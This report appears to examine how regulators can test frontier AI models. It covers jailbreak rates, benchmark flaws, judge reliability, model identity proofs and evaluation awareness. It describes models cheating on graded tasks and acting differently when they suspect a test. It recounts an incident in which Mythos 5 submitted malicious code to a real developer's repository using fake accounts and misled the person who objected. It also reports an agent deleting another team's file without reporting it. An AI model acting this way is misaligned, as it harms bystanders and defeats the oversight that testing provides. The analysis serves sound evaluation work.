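Suppose one use in a thousand is of a kind nobody thought to test, and the model fails on 5% of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 50 in a million, or 50,000 failures a day at a billion daily uses. Ten million trials from the test set without a failure would not reveal this, because none would include that kind of use. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.3 in a million, which is too low by a factor of more than 150.

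Some users also look for failures on purpose. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt, a request designed to get round a model's safeguards, will succeed. In November that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made a hundred would have a 76% chance of getting through at least once against Astra and an over 99% chance against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal and a developer may notice the pattern and close the account. Once someone finds a method that works, others can copy it, so failures can come in a burst instead of at a steady rate.

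A model's behaviour can also depend on the other agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments covered six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted went on to cheat themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even if tests of single agents accurately measure a low rate of cheating, a business that runs the same model in teams could see a far higher one.

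Testers can partly make up for this by creating the situations they fear. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the British institute simulated cybersecurity exercises and watched for unauthorised attacks (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). It switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt without them. This can reveal a fault in far fewer trials than a sample of ordinary use would need. But the resulting rate doesn't estimate how often the fault will appear in ordinary use, where the filters are on and most people are not running cyber exercises. A model that recognises the simulation may also behave differently in it, and running more trials doesn't correct for that.

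### A capability score is a lower bound

A capability score shows the least that a model can do. If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do the task, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools, too little time or poor instructions.

ARC-AGI-3 gives an unusually clear example of how much a model's score can depend on the test set-up. It is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% on a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks.

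The difference lay mainly in memory. The standard set-up lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Allowing more reasoning did not close the gap. Scores on the standard set-up ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, while those on the adapted one never fell below 96.7%. The best adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

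ARC Prize publishes the results of both set-ups because they measure different things. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing developers because it is the same for all of them. But suppose these were tests of a dangerous skill, and any model scoring above 80% needed extra safeguards before release. GPT-6 Astra would score below the limit on the standard set-up and above it on the adapted one, so a regulator using only the standard set-up would wrongly pass it. To enforce a limit on dangerous capability, the regulator should use the best set-up anyone can find. The developer usually knows most about which set-up works best, and has little reason to volunteer it.

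A better testing set-up may emerge after a model's release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, overhauled its set-up for a popular coding benchmark in February 2026 and retested key models. Their performance improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Customers and attackers can improve a model's performance in the same way after it has passed, so a threshold for dangerous capability needs to be somewhat below the level that would actually be dangerous.

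### When the model is too good for the test

A test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails for lack of ability. In the first half of 2026, METR's tasks no longer set such a limit for Anthropic's strongest models. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

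In June, METR (2026) tested the successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its own hardest software tasks before release. It hoped to set a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities but could not. The model completed some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had completed, although it occasionally misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in a more open-ended piece of research. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this conclusion on the test, past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, and wrote that greater confidence would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

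METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would outgrow a task suite with room for three doublings in less than a year. METR's own November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

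Models still have some room to improve on tasks that call for judgement. In one such task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But people have to grade such work, so testing is slower and the results are easier to dispute.

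Other tests have quickly gone from too hard to too easy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) covers AISI's most demanding simulated computer network, which tests whether a model can attack a well-defended company. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. The results clearly show that the models improved, but not how much harder a network GPT-6.2 Astra could break into.

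Measurements are uncertain even within a test's range. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours, but the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the estimate. The measurements of how long people take are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a measured horizon of 16 hours could correspond to anything from 7 to 37 hours.

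The estimated rate of progress is much more reliable, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. So the measure is better suited to showing that models are improving quickly than to deciding whether a particular model has reached a threshold. Equal increases in task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

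### How a benchmark wears out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks, each built from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source software projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and tries to fix the bug. Hidden tests check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks before choosing the 500, and published the benchmark in August 2024.

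Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 tasks that one of its older models did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. Others checked whether the model had fixed faults that the description left out.

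That comes to 82 bad tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, even if every unaudited task was sound. A model that solved all the good tasks and none of the bad ones would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The second problem pushed scores up. The projects are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 produced the exact repair for one task from a short fragment of its description. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling a detail from the project's release notes. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the later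 history of each project so that a model can't look up the answer, but this doesn't prevent a model from recalling an answer it saw in training.

Because one error lowered scores and another raised them, the total no longer showed which model was the better programmer. OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

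A law that named either benchmark would have been out of date within months. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published ranking should come with an audit trail. It would include audit results, any requirements hidden in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on the tasks left after cleaning. A regulator would need at least this much information to refuse a model because of its score.

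A sound benchmark can fail to measure what a regulator needs to know. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, even though the two models in the title lead its index of AI capabilities. A regulator that wanted to know how reliably a model does real work would learn more from tasks like those than from the model's ranking on the index.

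### Who marks the answers?

A model can also pass a test by cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and audited every run. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test's files. Without those passes, the average fell to 26.1%. When a capability score includes cheated passes, it is no longer a reliable lower bound on what the model can do, because a model that copied the answer has not shown that it could carry out the attack.

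Earlier checks had found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST reported it in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because NIST's is a share of all logs and the other is a share of passes, and cheating also varies with the model and its access to the internet. Still, the score without cheating was well over a third lower than the reported one, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Telling the models not to cheat, and threatening to fail them if they did, cut the propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the warnings increased it in four models.

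Government testers have the same problem. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, searched its own logs and found models using leaked solutions and exploiting weaknesses in the grading. AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, since the monitor can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such a monitor by planting shortcuts in its tasks and using software to detect when a model takes one. The count is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but a model may also find others.

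Many safety tests need a judgement that no simple program can make, such as whether an answer would really help a poisoner. Testers often give that job to another language model, called a judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts when it compared the same answers repeatedly. On average, it took 11 comparisons for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict that 50 comparisons would give.

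Other results look more reassuring. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both images and text, scored the same answers three times and got nearly the same averages. An average can be stable even when many of the individual verdicts behind it are not. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found its averages steady enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to separate models ranked next to each other. A regulator therefore has stronger evidence for refusing a model when it relies on a high average failure rate than when it relies on one judge's verdict on one conversation.

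A regulator also has to choose which judge to use. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judges on about 350 safety prompts in six languages. The judges often disagreed, and they were less reliable on subjective criteria and on subtle or regulated kinds of harm, which are the cases a regulator would most want settled. The scoring instructions may matter too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier work in which formatting changes alone moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though it also cites evidence that crude scoring methods exaggerate such swings. If the regulator doesn't choose the judge and its instructions in advance, a developer that fails the test can ask for a different judge.

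### Could a ranking serve as a pass mark?

Despite these faults, outsiders can measure differences between models that matter to the public. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which they cheated. At the low end, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, assigned to free space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

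Grading errors could not plausibly explain the difference between 62.8% and 0.8%. A regulator that wanted to refuse models that cheat in more than a quarter of these runs could use Gray Swan's test to identify the worst of them. Gray Swan tested models that were already public, but it could run the same test before release if developers gave it access.

A limit of 5% would be much harder to apply. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Because that interval includes 5%, whether the model passes would depend on the burden of proof. It would pass if the regulator went by the estimate or had to show that the true rate is above 5%, but it would fail if the developer had to show that the true rate is below 5%.

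More repetitions would narrow the interval only up to a point. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, which shows how consistently a model behaves in that scenario but not how it behaves in situations outside the 25 tested. Suppose a model always cheats in one kind of situation that makes up 5% of its real work. Even if testers chose 25 scenarios at random from that work, they would miss that kind 28% of the time, since 0.95 to the power of 25 is 0.28. Gray Swan's scenarios were not chosen at random, so nobody knows how close Astra's 0.8% rate on them is to its rate when customers use it.

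The ranking also covers only one kind of misbehaviour, cheating. When Gray Swan tested how well models resist instructions hidden in material they read as agents, Google's newest models were among the strongest. A developer could be well above the minimum on one of these tests and below it on the other.

Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. A regulator that adopted its scores would want to control that relationship. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which is sensible after what happened to SWE-bench Verified. But a developer whose release was blocked because of a secret test would ask a court to let it see the questions, and the regulator could not reuse them once the developer had seen them. An expert bound to confidentiality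 could inspect them for the court instead, and the regulator could publish each set after replacing it.

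## Is the model that is tested the same as the model people use?

A test result describes the system that the testers ran. Customers may get a different system under the same name, with other filters or tools around it. Even the same system may behave in ways that never appeared in the test, because the model detected the test and acted differently. A regulator can look for differences between systems in a developer's records and computers, but a difference in behaviour is harder to trace because it can arise without anyone changing the system.

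### One name, several systems

A customer uses the weights together with the provider's filters, system prompt, tools (such as a web browser) and limits on how long the model may work. Fable is much weaker than Mythos at hacking only because of its filters.

It can be hard to tell which version of a model a test result describes, as AISI's tests of Mythos 5 in July 2026 show. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, said the test conditions did not reflect commercial use of the model. But members of an invitation-only programme for defensive security work get Mythos 5 from Anthropic without the classifiers built into Fable 5. The tests were therefore poor evidence of what the public could get from Fable, but rather better evidence of what an invited company's copy of Mythos might do.

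The tools a model controls can affect its behavior as much as filters do. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models eleven tasks in which an innocent instruction hides a danger. In one, an operator asks a laboratory robot to put everything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, but one item is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is only for reagents. Each model received the same information in six settings, from a written question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of episodes in the chat setting and 47% in the simulator. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights are public, went from 2% to 80%, so a regulator that tested it only in chat would have learned little about how safely it would control a robot.

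The increase came from the three models with public weights. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. Alt also connected DeepSeek to the simulated robot through two different pieces of software, and counted 35 unsafe episodes with one and 38 with the other. Some changes of set-up make little difference, but a regulator can't assume that about a particular change until someone has tested it.

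### What a certificate would have to pin down

If a regulator approves a system, its certificate has to identify more than the model's name.

| What can differ | How it might change | What the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or a smaller and cheaper copy | A digital fingerprint of the tested file, to compare with the file in use |
| Safeguards | Looser filters, or exemptions for some customers | The filters' versions and settings, and a list of exemptions |
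| System instructions | A new system prompt, or none for businesses that build on the model | The full text for each product, with the date of every change |
| Tools | Internet access, longer working time, control of other software | The tools and permissions that the tested version had |

It is easy to check whether two model files are identical. Standard software can reduce a file of any size to a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, and changing a single number in the weights produces a different fingerprint. An inspector can compare two fingerprints without seeing the weights. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the provider uses that file to answer customers, since the provider may run many models and send some requests to a cheaper one.

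The regulator would also have to decide which changes require a new test. Cancelling the certificate after every change would be a mistake, because developers adjust filters to block newly discovered attacks, and waiting for approval would leave known vulnerabilities open. Training the model further is a stronger reason to repeat the full test than adjusting a filter.

A regulator can also buy ordinary accounts after release and repeat part of the test. If the tested version gave dangerous answers to 1% of requests and the released version gives them to 2%, the regulator would need to send about 2,300 requests to each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. This check works for fairly common faults but not for rare ones, for the sampling reasons already given. It also can't show which weights produced the answers, but that may not matter to a regulator if the answers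 are equally safe.

### Proving which model answered

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) offers firmer evidence of a model's identity. Users currently can't check that an answer came from the model the provider names. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the text in transit. Anthropic considers the output alone an unreliable way to tell, even when the answers are good.

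With a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider first publishes a commitment to its model. This short string doesn't reveal the weights, but it prevents the provider from later passing off other weights as the committed ones. When the model answers a request, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. Anthropic and its academic partners use a type of proof called a zkSNARK, which anyone can check without seeing the weights or repeating the whole computation.

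A regulator could write the commitment into its certificate. Evaluators would test the committed model, and an inspector could later demand proof that an answer given to a customer came from the same weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proving which model produced an answer, has a high overhead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times. MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design in which the model uses only part of its weights for each piece of text. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes the prototype as "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

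At that price providers are unlikely to prove every answer, but they could prove a random sample. Proving one answer in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 10% to the computing bill. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The provider would have to finalize its record of requests and answers before the regulator drew the sample, because otherwise it could use the approved model only for the requests it expected the regulator to pick. A missing proof would have to count as a failed check.

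Even a perfect proof about the weights would not show whether a provider is running Fable or Mythos, because their weights are identical. A provider could switch off every filter outside the model and still produce valid proofs. To prevent this, the provider would also have to commit to the filters and the system prompt, and the proof would have to cover them. A proof of identity does not measure quality, so it can be valid even when the approved model gives a dangerous answer. It also requires the provider's cooperation, so it does not cover people who download published weights and alter them.

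### A model that recognises the test

Suppose that the regulator solves all of this, and that customers use exactly the system that passed. The result could still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness is the recognition itself. What matters for a standard is how much the behaviour changes with it, and Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of that change:

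ED = *T* − *D*,

where *T* is how often the model shows some behaviour in test-like conditions and *D* is how often it shows the same behaviour, on the same tasks, in conditions like ordinary use.

In their invented example, a regulator allows a model to scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to comply) in at most 10% of cases. The model schemes in 5% of test cases, so it seems to pass. But if other evidence indicates an ED of −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 + 20, or 25%, far over the limit.

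Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that the ED can't be calculated from an average score. Over an equal mix of test-like and ordinary conditions, a model that always shows the behaviour in test-like conditions and never in ordinary ones averages 50%. A model that shows it half the time in both also averages 50%, but its ED is 0, while the first model's is 1. More trials of the same mix wouldn't distinguish the two models if only the average were reported. To measure the ED, testers have to create both conditions and compare the results, which is impossible when a task exists only as a test.

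A successful attack in a test still shows that the model is capable of it. A claim that the model attacks in fewer than 5% of cases is much less reliable, and a minimum quality standard usually depends on that kind of claim.

Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues. Models don't always write down such suspicions. Using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, Anthropic found signs of recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show exactly how much recognition goes unmentioned, but a regulator that counted only written suspicions would probably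 count too few.

Recognising a test can also change what a model does. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. This is better evidence than a comparison of runs in which the model did and did not suspect a test, because the researchers themselves changed the factor they were studying.

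For its newest models, Anthropic does publish a figure that connects recognising a test to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signs that the model recognised a test were linked to a concrete choice it made. The share for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. The complaint seems justified, because a regulator trying to correct a test score with the 43% figure wouldn't know whether to move the score up or down.

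### Recognition often changes little

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models, all much smaller than frontier models. Each model judged whether 500 conversations came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, 24 models did better than guessing, and the best scored 0.714. People in an earlier study scored 0.819.

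The models' modest ability to spot tests depended partly on the format of the prompts. When the researchers used real requests that could look like benchmark questions, and test questions that could look like real requests, the best score fell to 0.622. Several models that had seemed good at spotting tests dropped to about the level of guessing.

The researchers also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests and varied the framing. Without framing, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the researchers told the models that a grader would assess the answer, as one would expect if models behave better when observed. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the researchers stressed that the situation was real. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant change, though some changes were large. One model complied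 30 percentage points more often when the request was framed as hypothetical.

Nayan and colleagues then checked whether their measures rose and fell together across models. Only one of 15 correlations was significant, a strong one between how well a model spotted tests and how well it resisted changes of framing. These results come from small models and may not carry over to frontier models, but they are a good reason not to accept a single "awareness score" from any developer.

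SayDo suggests a larger effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The model may have behaved more safely because it suspected a test, but the type of episode may also explain some of the difference. Models with visible reasoning showed suspicion in 19% of the question-and-answer episodes and only 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. The question-and-answer episodes were also safer overall. Across all six models, 21% of them were unsafe, compared with 43% of the step-by-step episodes.

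There were about twice as many question-and-answer episodes, so a rough calculation with the rates just given suggests that the suspicious episodes would be unsafe 24% of the time and the others 29%, even if suspicion had no effect. The different mix of settings might explain more than those five points for DeepSeek, because its rates varied so much between settings.

A model can behave less safely because it suspects that it is being tested. In one episode, DeepSeek was instructed to mix bleach with acid. It noted that it was probably in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct response, but then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with the pour.

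### The July incident

In July 2026, AISI tested models on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found that in 10 runs a model had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

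In the worst case, Mythos 5 treated a real developer's software repository as part of the challenge. It submitted a malicious change and used fake accounts to press for approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer warned about the code, and that Mythos 5 replied with reassurances and tried to add it again. The maintainer never accepted the change, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. The test was partly at fault, because the instructions for some challenges prohibited the intended solution.

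In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically continues from a summary of its work so far. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

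The researchers also asked Mythos 5 direct questions instead of letting it continue. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An examiner who only interviewed the model would have found its judgement sound, but when it was allowed to continue with the same information, it kept attacking. Five other models showed a similar gap between what they answered and what they did.

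A second experiment covered 100 simulated scenarios and eight models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Runs in which it concluded that its tool results were fabricated | Main reason it gave for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
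| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both got a perfect score of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties. It might attack if the attack were easier, so its score is less trustworthy.

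Astra nearly always concluded that its surroundings were fake, yet it still attacked in about a third of runs, which is evidence against the view that recognising a fake environment makes models behave. A model that believes nothing is real may be more willing to attack because nobody can get hurt, while a model that believes someone is examining its conduct may be less willing. Järviniemi and colleagues measured the two beliefs separately because the first could make a test overestimate misbehaviour and the second could make it underestimate it.

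### Better training, or a better guess?

Anthropic and AISI agree that Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked far less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic says improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

AISI has good grounds for its doubt. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but in a much larger share of the newer Claude models' runs. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts from the replay of the original incident by hand and judged that suspecting a test generally led models not to attack.

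Anthropic's explanation also has some support. Opus 5 attacked in 1% of runs. If 80% of its runs had contained written suspicion (an invented figure) and every attack had fallen in the other 20%, the attack rate in that 20% would still be only 5%, against 60% for Mythos 5. The unsuspicious runs could match Mythos 5's rate only if they made up fewer than one in 50 of all runs. So unless nearly every run contained written suspicion, it can't account for the whole improvement.

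That argument has two weaknesses. A model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so. Suspicion may also arise mainly in runs where an attack is already likely, in which case the runs without it would have been harmless anyway. The newer models' stated reasons don't settle the question either, because a model that is careful only in tests would also write that an attack was out of scope. Rerunning the same 100 scenarios would not help much. An experiment like OpenAI and Apollo's, which changes only the model's suspicion, would help more.

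A regulator can't wait indefinitely for that experiment. It could reasonably refuse to approve Mythos 5 on this evidence, since the model attacked often and rarely suspected that it was in an alignment test. To approve Opus 5.5 because of its 0% attack rate, the regulator would need more confidence that the result holds outside the simulation.

### If the model stops writing it down

Nearly everything known about the incident comes from what the models wrote while they worked. Järviniemi and colleagues had access to the full written reasoning and considered it crucial, though they could not verify that it reflected the models' actual reasons. Written reasoning can also mislead when the model conceals nothing. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning had led it to conclude that its actions were acceptable.

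Training could make this evidence less reliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them.

An outside evaluator who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted would report an improvement in both cases. The evaluator would have to know how the developer trained the model to know how far to trust its reasoning. Deeper access would help, because evaluators could also look for signs inside the model. Models can also be made to underperform on purpose, and testers have no reliable way to detect this.

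### Volkswagen's software and the road test

Car regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. In a notice of September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

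Researchers at West Virginia University discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test would never have revealed the problem. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair, but California's regulator tested them again and the problem remained. The company admitted the truth only when the regulators would not approve its diesel models for the next year.

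The lesson from Volkswagen applies in part to AI models. A regulator should test models in conditions they can't distinguish from ordinary use, and compare the results with those of the official test. The power to withhold approval also helps the regulator get an explanation from the company. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, and investigators could look for the instructions that did it. A model may learn to act differently in tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can point to a line of code that makes it do so. The threat of a fine is also less effective at preventing a fault that the developer doesn't know about.

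Car emissions are also easier to measure than harm from AI models. A car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, and an instrument can measure them on any road. An AI model may do serious harm in one conversation in a million, and somebody has to judge whether the answer was harmful.

Above all, a road test of a dangerous model can hurt people, whereas the university's road tests of cars added only a little pollution. AISI ran its July tests with live internet access, which made them about as close to a road test as an evaluation of hacking can be. During those tests, Mythos 5 directed some of its conduct at a real software maintainer who had never agreed to take part. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. This protects bystanders, but it makes evaluators rely more on simulations, which the newest models are increasingly likely to recognise.

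## What do developers know that regulators do not, and does disclosure close the gap?

A regulator could settle some doubts about test results by reading the developer's records. AISI can't tell whether newer Claude models attacked less because of better training or because they recognised the test, but Anthropic at least knows what the training consisted of. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that developers disclose little of this kind of information. If developers disclosed more, voluntarily or by law, a regulator might be able to enforce a standard without much testing of its own.

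### Five kinds of private information

Knowing a model's training data and methods helps a regulator interpret its test scores. A developer can check whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data, and it knows whether the model was penalised during training for what it wrote in its reasoning. The developer can also look for the cause of a fault. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic carried out an investigation that nobody outside the company could have. It searched its training data, as far back as the Claude 4 series, for the source of the biased reasoning behind one of the attacks. It found no single cause, but found that more alignment training reduced the problem on a separate test.

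A developer knows the test results it chose not to publish and how many attempts were behind the ones it did. Its internal results can also differ greatly from outsiders' results. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever attacked in AISI's simulated scenarios, but in Anthropic's own replication of an attack, both took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. Both results can be right because the scenarios were different, but a regulator that had seen only AISI's figures would have thought much better of the two models. In this case, Anthropic published the 30% figure itself.

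Failures during development show how a model behaves in situations that no tester planned. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) suggests that when such a failure reaches the outside world, the victims may not report it. Claude had entered the systems of three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed.

Monitoring records are logs of what a model did and what it wrote while doing it. For a released model, they are the best evidence of how often a fault occurs in real use, which testers can only guess at before release. For an unreleased model, the nearest equivalent is the log of its work for the company's staff.

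Unreleased models affect the quality of released ones, because developers use them to write code, generate training data and test other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could manipulate safety research or poison its successor's training data. A regulator that tested only the successor would have to find any resulting fault, possibly without knowing that the earlier model existed.

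### Models that never leave the company

Developers' staff often use versions of a model with fewer safeguards and more system access than the versions customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other models. It can change from week to week as engineers retrain it or connect it to new tools, so there may be no release date on which a regulator could require a test. Customers, journalists and independent researchers often discover the faults of released models, but they never see the internal ones.

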